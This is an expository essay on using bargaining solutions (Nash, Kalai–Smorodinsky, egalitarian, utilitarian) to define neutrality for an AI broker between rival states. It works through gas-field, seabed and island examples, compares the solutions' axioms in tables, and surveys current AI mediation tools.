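# Bargaining solutions as a definition of neutrality for an AI broker between rival states

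## The bargaining problem and the proposal for an AI broker

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that neither can impose alone. It grew out of the old economic puzzle of a single seller facing a single buyer, and it provides exact rules for choosing one agreement among the many that both sides would prefer to none. Some designers of AI systems that help people reach deals have adopted these rules. An AI broker would be a third party that helps rival states reach a deal. Neither state would use it without some assurance that it does not lean towards the other, and a bargaining rule looks like a way to provide this. The system would take in what each state wants and what each would have if talks failed, apply a published formula, and propose the result as the even-handed deal.

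### Nash's model

The formulas all act on an object that the mathematician John Nash described in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two individuals who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He listed "state trading between two nations" as an example, but he worked through a simpler case in which Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gave each object one number for its worth to Bill and another for its worth to Jack. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, so the swap becomes the point (8, 3) on a graph. Every other swap becomes a point in the same way, and making no swap is the point (0, 0).

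A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the parties could get from an agreement or a lottery over agreements. The disagreement point is the pair they would get without a deal, here (0, 0). Lotteries count because Bill and Jack can agree to toss a coin between two swaps, and the average payoffs from this and other gambles fill the gaps between the payoffs from individual swaps.

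An agreement is Pareto-efficient, or simply efficient, when no alternative makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Trading only the book for the pen is not efficient. Both do better if Bill adds the whip, the ball and the bat, and Jack adds the toy and the knife, since Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they make the same trade but Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4. Both of these larger trades are efficient, so deciding who gets the ball requires a further rule, called a bargaining solution.

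The same construction applies to states. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), a survey of the field, uses it to model a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff the candidate will charge on European goods. The analyst first lists the possible agreements, then works out what happens without one (the old tariff stays and the accession talks end), then finds out how much each side values each outcome, and finally represents the negotiation as a set of payoff pairs. The third step would require an empirical study, which Kıbrıs did not attempt for a textbook example but a broker would need to carry out.

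In the model, any point other than disagreement requires both parties' consent, but either can cause disagreement alone by walking away. The rules for choosing a point depend only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. If a treaty on fishing quotas and a treaty on troop withdrawals had the same feasible set and disagreement point, every rule would give them the same answer. Economists call this property welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have objected to it.

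Nash openly idealised his two bargainers as highly rational, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed of each other's tastes, with neither able to affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Rival states meet hardly any of these conditions. They conceal what they want, and they can hurt each other without consent. These simplifications are acceptable in theory, but a broker that relied on the theory would need some substitute for the information Nash assumed the bargainers had.

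### Payoffs, gambles and risk

The numbers in Nash's table are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They represent a party's choices among gambles, not amounts of money or happiness. For example, a government might end up with all of a disputed gas field, half of it or none. Its payoff is set at 1 for the whole field and 0 for nothing. To find its payoff from half the field, we can offer it a choice between half the field for certain and a gamble that yields the whole field with probability p and otherwise nothing. The payoff is the value of p at which the government doesn't care which it gets.

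Nash assumed that a party can rank any two prospects and that its rankings are consistent, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. He also assumed that, for any three prospects, the party finds some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one, and that replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as before. A party that satisfies these conditions behaves as if it attached a number to every outcome and valued a gamble at the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes.

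The conditions do not determine the numbers completely. Multiplying all of a party's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, gives new numbers that describe the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash used part of this freedom to set each party's disagreement payoff at zero. The unit can still be chosen separately for each party, so the model gives no way to tell whether a payoff of 0.7 for one state is more or less than a payoff of 0.5 for another.

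Payoffs of this kind also record attitudes to risk. Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and it shows as a payoff function that flattens as the share grows. A small example makes this concrete. States A and B divide one unit of a good, which may as well be the gas field. If they fail to agree, both get 0. A's payoff equals its share, and B's payoff is the square root of its share, so if A takes a share x, the payoffs are

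A: x  B: √(1 − x)

B is the risk-averse party. Its payoff is the square root of its share of the field, so a quarter of the field gives it 0.5, the same as a coin toss for the whole field. B would therefore accept a certain quarter in place of the coin toss, whereas A would insist on a certain half. Half the field gives B about 0.71, so B values a certain half as much as a 71 per cent chance of the whole.

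The feasible set consists of the curve from (0, 1), where B has the whole field, to (1, 0), where A has it, and everything between that curve and the disagreement point at (0, 0). Every division that uses up the field lies on the curve and is efficient. Tossing a coin for the field gives (0.5, 0.5), which is not efficient because an equal split gives A the same 0.5 and B about 0.71. Kıbrıs used the same pair of payoff functions in one version of the tariff negotiation, with the candidate country as the risk-averse side. The two states are bargaining over which point on the curve to settle on, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions do not all give the same point.

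### Prediction or recommendation

Economists have read bargaining solutions both as predictions and as prescriptions, and Nash's own wording supports both readings. He introduced his solution as the amount of satisfaction each individual "should expect to get", which sounds like a forecast. Three pages later he described it as standing for the agreements that the two might accept as "fair bargains", which sounds more like a verdict. On the predictive reading, which Kıbrıs attributes to Nash, a rule describes the outcome that bargainers will reach and is tested against real negotiations. On the prescriptive reading, which Kıbrıs treats separately, a rule prescribes an outcome to the parties, much as an arbitrator would, and is judged by how well it helps them reach desirable agreements.

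An AI broker needs the second reading, in which a bargaining rule is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and arguments that support a rule under one reading do not automatically support it under the other. Nash assumed that the bargainers have equal skill. A forecaster can treat this as a simplification and correct for it by giving more weight to the side with better diplomats, but in a recommendation it becomes the moral position that better diplomats should not earn their state a larger share. States often fail to reach deals that would benefit both, which counts against efficiency as a description of their behavior but not as advice. If a study found that real treaties cluster around the point a formula selects, that would support the formula as a prediction, but it might only mean that stronger states usually get what their strength allows. Kıbrıs adds that a property desirable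 in one kind of negotiation need not be desirable in another, so a rule that suits a wage dispute does not automatically suit a border dispute.

### Who proposes an AI broker

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, is one of the more detailed accounts of what such a system might do. It describes automated negotiation and automated arbitration, among other things. In automated negotiation, each party confides its wishes to an AI delegate that works for it alone. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator system, which is run by a trusted third party or, in high-stakes cases, relies on cryptographic security and open code. The mediator can receive private information from each side without passing it on. It searches for deals that all parties will think well of and proposes them to the delegates, who report back to the parties.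 In automated arbitration, the parties include a clause in their contract that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator gathers documents, interviews both sides, weighs what legal precedent and ordinary morality would suggest, and judges which resolution is fairest. In some versions it also releases money held in escrow.

Of the two proposals, a mediator only proposes or facilitates a deal, while an arbitrator decides it. This difference matters a great deal for the parties' freedom but less for defining neutrality, because a mediator that proposes deals still has to choose among the many acceptable ones. If the parties trust it, its first draft will influence the final deal.

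Forethought hopes that AI mediation will, among other benefits, help nations avoid wars. It suggests starting with much smaller uses, some as minor as setting an office thermostat, because it holds that present technology can provide neither the security needed for high-stakes negotiation nor verifiable neutrality in arbitration. The proposed mediator would help all parties reach "fair and desired outcomes", but the proposal doesn't include a formula for "fair".

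Some writers on AI safety make a bolder, openly speculative argument that AI systems could enforce settlements as well as broker them. War and arms races waste resources that both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer. States fail to reach it because neither can rely on the other's promise after disarming, and because no institution exists that rivals would trust with enough force to punish a breach. AI systems that controlled weapons under fixed rules might become that institution, if they could construct the deal and leaders trusted them. On this view, the terms would reflect the balance of power when the parties settled, and might then hold indefinitely. Both sides could well have reason to sign such a settlement, but that would not show that the broker was even-handed, which matters more the longer the terms last.

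Mediator.ai, a service that opened in April 2026, already combines a language model with Nash's bargaining solution, though for private disputes. *Show HN*, its maker's launch notice on a programmers' forum, explains that Nash's solution is hard to use because it needs a utility function for each party, and even experts struggle to write one down for a complicated deal. The maker found that language models are poor at producing utility values directly but good at judging which of two drafts a person would prefer, and that many such comparisons yield an estimate of those values. So a language model interviews each party, and a genetic algorithm (which varies and recombines candidate drafts and keeps the better ones) searches for the agreement that scores best by Nash's standard.

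A practising mediator objected that mediators do not decide what is fair, and that the tool sounded closer to arbitration. The maker replied that the tool only suggests a draft, which either party can refuse. That is true, but the formula still determines which draft the parties see.

Adri, an AI mediator from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, seeks neutrality by another route. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), the company offers Adri as a cheaper tier for existing mediation providers and hopes that contracts will name it as the first stop in a dispute. Its founder, Renee Jackson, told Mediation Magazine, in *MedAItion*, that Adri follows the ethical standards set for human mediators and is instructed to disregard any demographic information it picks up. Adri's neutrality concerns how it treats people, and it leaves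 the terms to them. Neither product has a record between governments, and AI mediation is not yet the norm even in ordinary disputes, according to *AI Mediation* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Organisations have begun to use AI in procurement and to coach their own negotiators.

Coaching is also closer to what states do. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy in the talks over Ukraine, told a conference of the bank Sber that he discusses the details of a peace agreement with AI. UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), which relied on Russian media, quoted an example of his questions: "How can we make this agreement reflect the Russian position more". He did not name the AI systems, and according to a second Ukrainian report, Главком's *Спецпредставник Путіна використовує штучний інтелект до підготовки угоди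 з Україною* (2026), he gave no example of a clause that AI had helped to draft, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributes. In any case, he described using AI to help one party. Kyiv could ask a system of its own how to make the agreement reflect the Ukrainian position more, but a broker would have to answer both questions at once.

Such tools will also shape what a broker has to work with. In *Game Over*, the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller (2024) expects that AI will normally lead negotiators to agree quickly on a deal in the middle of a visible bargaining range. But he argues that sophisticated negotiators will respond by shifting the range itself, which moves the midpoint and therefore the deal.

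A formula that picks one point from the feasible set is therefore only part of a definition of neutrality. Someone also has to specify what each state would have without a deal, which agreements count as possible, what units to measure each side's gains in, and how far to believe what the two governments report about themselves. Even-handedness may instead be a property of how a broker conducts the talks, not of the deal, a view Adri's designers seem to favour. What would a formal definition of even-handedness have to specify before two rival states could both accept it?

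## Four bargaining solutions and the axioms behind them

Nash listed the conditions that any acceptable formula should meet, which economists call axioms, and then worked out which formula meets them all. Anyone who accepts a list of axioms that only one formula satisfies has to accept that formula too.

This method could suit a broker. Few foreign ministries will have a view on whether to maximise a product or a sum, but the broker's operators can restate an axiom as a promise about how the system will treat both sides. A government can then decide whether it wants that promise before it knows what it will have to give up. But no rule satisfies every axiom that a state might reasonably want.

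Let a and b stand for the payoffs that an agreement gives States A and B, dA and dB for their disagreement payoffs, and mA and mB for their ideal payoffs (the most each could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement). Each of the four main solutions selects the feasible agreement that makes some quantity as large as possible:

- Nash: the product (a − dA) × (b − dB)
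- Kalai–Smorodinsky: the smaller of (a − dA) / (mA − dA) and (b − dB) / (mB − dB)
- Egalitarian: the smaller of a − dA and b − dB
- Utilitarian: the sum a + b

Raising the smaller number in the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian formulas usually makes the two numbers equal, because the party that is ahead can give something up to the party that is behind.

### The Nash solution

Nash used four axioms, including efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Efficiency means that the broker will not pass over a deal that would make one government better off without making the other worse off. Symmetry means that two states in mirror-image positions get equal payoffs. A country's name, size or allies count only so far as they affect its payoffs or what it would have without a deal, so a strong state can still benefit considerably from its strength. Scale invariance means that changing the units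 of one party's payoffs does not change the agreement, so the broker never has to judge whether a gain matters more to one government than to the other.

The remaining axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the broker has proposed a treaty, and a court in one of the countries then rules out some of the treaties the broker passed over. If the proposed treaty is still possible, the broker should still propose it. Under this axiom, neither side can reopen a proposal because options the broker did not choose are no longer available.

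Nash proved that the product formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. In the division example, where x is A's share of the gas field, the product is x√(1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3. A gets two thirds of the field and B, the risk-averse state, gets one third, for payoffs of about 0.67 and 0.58.

Kıbrıs gives a version of the proof that takes a few lines, and the division example shows how it works. The aim is to show that any rule satisfying the four axioms must choose the same division.

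1. Multiply A's payoffs by 3/2 and B's by √3, which moves the Nash point to (1, 1). By scale invariance, this change of units does not affect which division the rule chooses.
2. Draw the line on which the two payoffs add up to 2. It passes through (1, 1), and no feasible point lies beyond it. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery that gave them (1, 1) nearly always and the other point occasionally, and with a small enough chance of the other point the product of their payoffs would rise above 1. But 1 is already the highest product available.
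3. Imagine a larger problem that contains every pair of payoffs on or below the line, down to a common floor low enough to take in the whole feasible set. The two parties are now in mirror-image positions. Symmetry requires equal payoffs and efficiency requires a point on the line, so the rule chooses (1, 1).
4. Return to the real problem, which is the imaginary one with some options removed. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence requires the rule to choose it again. In the original units, that point gives A two thirds of the field.

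The same steps work for any other feasible set, with different multipliers.

The imaginary problem in step 3 is odd because it includes payoffs that the field cannot provide. In the original units, the line runs from 1.33 for A and 0 for B to 0 for A and 1.15 for B, although the whole field is worth only 1 to either of them. The Nash solution is the midpoint of this line. A and B therefore get equal treatment in this larger, imaginary negotiation, and the independence axiom then extends the result to the actual field.

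Critics have therefore focused on independence. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that removing options can shift the balance of bargaining power, yet the axiom forces a rule to make the same choice regardless. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why unchosen options might matter. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. The second apple changes what taking one means, even though the guest never touches it. Similarly, A's claim to two thirds of the field might look weaker once A has lost any prospect of getting the whole.

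Independence has a practical advantage. Governments will argue about which treaties are possible, and a broker that follows the axiom can ignore any such argument about a treaty it would not have chosen anyway.

Symmetry is less controversial, but without it the other three axioms leave a family of weighted Nash rules, which raise A's gain to the power p and B's to the power 1 − p before multiplying them. Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power. In the division example, A's share is then 2p / (1 + p), so the two states would split the field equally if p were 1/3, which gives B's gain twice the weight of A's. The broker's designers could choose p to reach any division they liked and still claim to satisfy the other three axioms.

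### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaces independence with a condition about what happens when the parties' options improve. In its motivating example, two parties each get 0 if they disagree. The feasible set is at first a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75). It then expands, with the fourth corner moving to (1, 0.7).

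In the enlarged set, party 2 can get more than before whenever party 1 gets more than 0. If party 1 gets 0.75, the most party 2 can get rises from 0.75 to 0.775. If party 1 gets its maximum of 1, the most party 2 can get rises from 0 to 0.7. In the original set, the Nash solution gives each party 0.75, for a product of 0.5625. In the enlarged set, the largest product is 1 × 0.7, so party 1 rises to 1 and party 2 falls to 0.7, even though party 2's options have improved.

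The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this. Both ideal payoffs are 1 before and after the change, so giving each party the same fraction of its ideal payoff gives them equal payoffs. The upper edge of the enlarged set is the line b = 1 − 0.3a, which meets a = b at 1/1.3, so each party gets about 0.77, slightly more than before.

Suppose the new options depend on a pipeline that party 2 would help build. Under the Nash solution, party 2 would do better if nobody built it, so its negotiators would have a reason to keep the pipeline out of the talks. Kalai and Smorodinsky's individual monotonicity axiom rules this out. If the feasible set grows and the other side's ideal payoff stays the same, a party must not end up with less. A broker that follows this axiom could promise each government that it will never lose from new opportunities that do not raise its rival's best possible outcome.

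Nash's uniqueness proof removes hypothetical options from a larger problem, whereas this one starts with a smaller problem and adds back the actual options. Rescaling puts the disagreement point at (0, 0) and both ideal payoffs at 1, so the solution lies at a point (k, k). Kıbrıs first takes the smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k). This set is symmetric, so any rule satisfying the axioms must choose (k, k) there. He then adds back the missing options. The ideal payoffs have not changed, so by monotonicity neither party's payoff can fall below k. Since (k, k) is efficient in the full set, neither can rise above k. Kıbrıs credits the formula to Howard Raiffa's work in 1953.

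In the division example, each state would get a payoff of 1 from the whole field, so the solution gives them equal payoffs. Solving x = √(1 − x) gives A a share of about 0.618 and B a share of about 0.382, and both payoffs are about 0.618.

A broker cannot combine independence and monotonicity while keeping the other three axioms, because independence then leaves only the Nash solution and monotonicity leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* (2014) considers a compromise: rules that give each party at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two solutions. In the division example, such a rule would guarantee B between 1/3 and 0.382 of the field. A broker could reasonably commit to that range, but Rachmilevitch showed that adding independence to the guarantee leaves only the Nash solution,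 and adding monotonicity leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Both solutions also guarantee each party at least half of its largest possible gain, which is what it would expect if a coin toss decided who dictated the terms.

No rule can satisfy all four Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms when three or more states are bargaining. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, cite a 1979 proof of this by the economist Alvin Roth, and they use a modified form of monotonicity for more than two parties. They study machine learning problems in which a single predictive model has to serve several groups of people, and they treat the groups as bargainers and a crude default prediction as the disagreement point.

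One of their tests used age alone to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Age is about ten times more informative for the non-white group. A method that minimised the largest absolute shortfall of either group from its own best model achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but left white workers worse off than under the default. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution achieved 57 per cent of the possible improvement for each group. The possible gains here are calculated from data, whereas a broker would have to get much of that information from governments.

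### The egalitarian solution

In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) argued for equalising the gains themselves. Individual monotonicity protects a party only while the other side's ideal payoff stays the same, and a modified example shows why that may not be enough. Suppose that A and B can each get a payoff of at most 1 and can both get it at once, so that the feasible set is a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A new option then appears that would give A a payoff of 2 and B nothing. A's ideal payoff doubles, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.67). B loses a third of its payoff because of an option it would never have accepted.

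The egalitarian solution stays at (1, 1). It satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when the feasible set grows, even if the ideal payoffs change. This would be valuable in negotiations between rivals, because neither government would have a reason to obstruct a joint project for fear that its own payoff would shrink. Kalai showed that the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and translation invariance, which means that adding a constant to a party's payoffs does not change the chosen outcome.

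The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. It needs a common unit for the two states' gains, and doubling the numbers for one state changes the agreement. In the division example, it gives B 0.382 of the field, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, but only because we scored the whole field at 1 for each state.

Weak efficiency also has a drawback, because it rules out an agreement only if another would make both parties better off. If A could get at most 1 and B at most 2, with both maximums available in the same treaty, the egalitarian formula would select (1, 1). B could gain another unit without A losing anything, but the formula doesn't require the broker to mention it. A broker could add a second step that gives a party such gains, but the result would be unequal and could break strong monotonicity.

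### The utilitarian solution and the timing of a deal

The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of payoffs. In the division example, the sum is x + √(1 − x), which peaks at x = 3/4, leaving B with a quarter of the field. Each further slice adds less to B's payoff than the one before, and once B has a quarter, another slice would add less to B's payoff than it would take from A's. The payoffs are 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, a total of 1.25, compared with about 1.24 for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and 1.21 for an equal split. B therefore gives up a good deal of gas for a small rise in the total.

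The disagreement point does not appear in the formula. If A could secure a payoff of 0.8 without a deal, the formula would still give A 0.75, and A would reject the deal. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the choice to agreements that both parties prefer to disagreement solves this problem. Like the egalitarian solution, the utilitarian solution needs a common unit.

The main axiomatic argument for the sum concerns timing. States often negotiate while something important is uncertain, and they can settle now or wait until they know. Suppose A and B have to divide a strip of seabed before or after a geological survey. The survey is equally likely to find plain seabed, in which case the whole strip is worth 1 to either state, or gas that only A can bring ashore, in which case it is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. Payoffs are proportional to shares, and without a deal both states get nothing.

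If the states wait for the survey, the Nash solution splits the strip in half whatever the survey finds. Before the survey, A's expected payoff from waiting is 0.75 and B's is 0.5. If they settle before the survey, they can make the treaty conditional on its result, and the Nash solution gives B the whole strip if it is plain and A the whole strip if there is gas. A's expected payoff rises to 1 and B's is still 0.5. The Nash solution therefore gives the same two states different deals depending on when they settle.

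Early settlement harms neither party in this case, but it can in others. Suppose the states are equally likely to end up dividing one unit, with payoffs equal to their shares, or facing Kalai and Smorodinsky's enlarged problem, where the Nash solution is (1, 0.70). If they wait to learn which problem they face, party 1 has an expected payoff of 0.75 and party 2 has 0.60. If they settle in advance, the Nash solution gives each an expected 0.675. Party 1 would want to wait and party 2 would want to settle early, so a neutral broker would have to favor one of them when choosing the timing of the talks.

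In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), Myerson proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both efficiency and linearity. Linearity requires that solving the problem in advance give the same expected payoffs as waiting and solving whichever problem arises. In the seabed case, a utilitarian broker would give the strip to A if there is gas, whether the states signed before or after the survey. A weaker condition, concavity, lets early settlement change the expected payoffs as long as neither party expects to lose by it. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, efficiency and independence together. In the seabed case, the egalitarian solution gives both states an expected 0.67 if they settle early and 0.58 if they wait.

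A broker that satisfied linearity could promise both governments that stalling will not improve their terms, which is valuable in talks between rivals, where delay is a common tactic. But the utilitarian rule offers B very little in return. If there is gas, B gets nothing, and if the seabed is plain, every division gives the same total, so the rule does not require the broker to compensate B. B might accept such a treaty in advance if it were guaranteed a favourable division in the plain case, but it might not honour the treaty after the survey found gas.

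### One indivisible prize

A further objection to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions comes from the theory of choice under risk on which they rest. Suppose A and B both claim an uninhabited island that they cannot share. Each values it at 1 and gets 0 without a deal. The broker can give the island to A, for payoffs of (1, 0), give it to B, for (0, 1), or toss a coin, for expected payoffs of (0.5, 0.5). The Nash products are 0, 0 and 0.25, so the coin toss is strictly best under the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solution.

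Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that no rational arbitrator could strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results, A having the island and B having it. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the toss's value to the arbitrator is the average of the values of those results, so it cannot exceed both. A broker with this preference therefore violates the conditions that the model imposes on the states themselves.

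Peitler strengthens the point by adding a risk of destruction to the toss. Suppose the only available lottery has a 90 per cent chance of leaving the island useless to both states and otherwise picks a winner at random. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.05, and the product is 0.0025. Giving the island to one state makes the product zero, so a broker using the Nash solution would run the lottery instead. Peitler shows that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both favour the lottery at any risk of destruction short of certainty.

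His alternative is relative utilitarianism, which divides each party's gain by its largest possible gain and maximises the sum. Unlike the ordinary utilitarian rule, it satisfies scale invariance. Peitler proves that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, independence restricted to cases where the ideal payoffs stay the same, and two axioms about lotteries. The first lottery axiom requires that an agreement chosen when lotteries are unavailable remain a valid choice when they become available, and the second that any lottery between two valid choices also be valid. In the division example both ideal payoffs are 1, so the rule gives the same result as the utilitarian one, a quarter for B.

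Some economists accept that the coin toss is irrational in this sense but prefer it anyway, because they think fairness requires an equal chance. Peitler replies that the toss appeals to us for reasons the model leaves out. People may care about the procedure for its own sake, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from rewarding a favourite. He sets these reasons aside, the last because his theory assumes an unbiased arbitrator.

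That reply is much weaker for a broker between states. Neither government can assume that the AI system is unbiased, and a public draw is one of the few procedures they could both check. A government that lost a draw could also explain the result at home more easily than one that lost to a machine's judgement. Peitler accepts that a rational arbitrator may prefer a public toss if the parties value the procedure, so his argument is against tosses that nobody sees or cares about.

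He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But these arbitrators usually have a contract or statute to apply, and one party often has the better claim. The island example is difficult because neither state has the better claim.

The utilitarian and relative utilitarian rules do not settle the island dispute either. All three options tie with a total of 1, so the broker needs a separate principle to choose among them. Peitler accepts this and suggests that a coin toss could break the tie. But the tie-break would then be the entire decision, so neither rule defines what even-handedness means for these two states.

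The objection is also limited in scope. Peitler notes that his axiom about introducing lotteries has no effect when the feasible set already contains everything a lottery could achieve. In the division example, a coin toss for the field is inefficient, so none of the rules calls for one. A lease or revenue-sharing agreement can often make an island divisible too, and a broker would do better to look for one before proposing a coin toss.

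### Which rule each state would want

In the division example, B's share is 1/4 under the utilitarian rule, 1/3 under the Nash solution and about 0.382 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. Nalebuff (2019) remarks that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side will choose the one that favours it, and that the sides may choose between sets of axioms in the same way. Here B would argue for monotonicity, and A would argue for settling before the uncertainty resolves.

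Kıbrıs describes a procedure by the economist Eric van Damme for parties who disagree about which rule to use. Each names a rule. If the two rules lead to different agreements, they cap each party's payoff at what its own rule gave it and apply both rules again to the remaining options. Suppose A names the Nash solution, which gives it a payoff of 0.667, and B names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives it 0.618. Under these caps, the Nash point stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky point moves because B's ideal payoff has fallen by more than A's, and B's payoff there drops to 0.597. Another round lowers it to 0.587, and it keeps falling towards 0.577, B's payoff under the Nash solution.

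Van Damme proved that when each party names a bargaining rule from a large class, the only stable outcome is for both to name the Nash solution. This happens because the Nash solution satisfies independence, meaning it stays the same when other options are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected that axiom, so B could fairly object that this seemingly neutral way to choose a rule had assumed the answer.

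The choice of rule matters more in some problems than in others. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, finds that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky points are never more than about 0.37 apart when both parties' disagreement payoffs are 0 and their ideal payoffs are 1. In the division example, the distance is about 0.06. Steinerberger calls the two solutions remarkably close, but a government might disagree because of the worst case, where the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1). There, party 2 gets its ideal payoff of 1 under the Nash solution and 0.67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

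The utilitarian solution can be much further away. If the last corner is instead at (1, 0.01), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each party about half, while the utilitarian solution gives party 1 its maximum payoff of 1 and party 2 only 0.01. Steinerberger compares this to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Here, though, party 1 needs only a very slight advantage.

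Han and colleagues conclude that no fairness criterion is best in every setting. They recommend choosing the axioms first, since these determine the rule. The table shows what a broker could promise two states under each rule.

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weak form | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from ties | Yes, apart from ties |
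| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Only if ideal payoffs stay the same | Yes | Yes | Only if ideal payoffs stay the same |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes, in the strong form | No | No |
| At least half of each side's largest possible gain | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same expected payoffs before and after uncertainty resolves | No | No | No, but neither side loses by settling early | Yes, apart from ties | Not in general |
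| Coin toss for an indivisible prize | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
| B's share in the division example | 1/3 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

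## Comparing one state's gain with another's

The egalitarian rule equalises the two states' gains, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of their payoffs. Both rules therefore need a common unit, which von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs lack. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not need one because they are scale invariant. A broker using the egalitarian or utilitarian rule would have to decide how to weigh one state's gain against the other's, and in the division example this decision can matter more than the choice of formula.

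### Doubling one state's units

Suppose the broker scores the whole gas field at 2 for A instead of 1 and leaves B's scores unchanged. A's payoff from a share x is now 2x, and A would still make the same choices as before.

The egalitarian rule now requires 2x = √(1 − x), which gives A about 0.39 of the field. B's share rises from 0.38 to 0.61, because each slice of gas appears to do more for A, so A needs less gas to stay level with B. The utilitarian rule maximises 2x + √(1 − x), which peaks at x = 15/16. B's share falls from 0.25 to 0.06, because giving a slice to A now adds more to the total.

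Under the Nash solution, the product doubles at every possible division, so the same division still maximizes it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A's gain and its largest possible gain both double, so the fraction is unchanged. The table also shows what happens if the broker halves A's payoffs.

| Rule | B's share in the original units | With A's payoffs doubled | With A's payoffs halved |
|---|---|---|---|
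| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

A broker that announced the utilitarian rule could give B anything from a sixteenth of the field to all of it by changing the unit for A's gains by at most a factor of two. A government would want the broker to score that government's gains high under the utilitarian rule and low under the egalitarian rule.

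Both rules require the broker to compare the states' gains, which is different from comparing how well off the states are. A broker might be certain that B is poorer and still not know whether an additional share of the gas would benefit B more than A.

### Candidate units

Money is the obvious candidate for a common scale. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes the case money suits best, in which each party's overall payoff is its wealth plus what it would pay for its share of a good. Payoffs then measure willingness to pay on a fixed, common scale, and Peitler also considers the utilitarian sum applicable in such cases.

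Suppose A would pay $10 billion for a strip of land and B would pay $2 billion, and each values any part of the strip in proportion to its size. If neither can pay the other, the utilitarian rule gives the whole strip to A. The egalitarian rule gives A one sixth and B five sixths, so that each gains about $1.7 billion. If A can compensate B, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all have A take the strip and pay B $5 billion. The utilitarian rule also gives A the strip but doesn't determine the payment. So payments can remove most of the disagreement between the formulas if the states are willing to trade what they are disputing for cash. But willingness to pay also depends on wealth, and A may offer five times as much because it is richer, even if the strip matters more to B's people.

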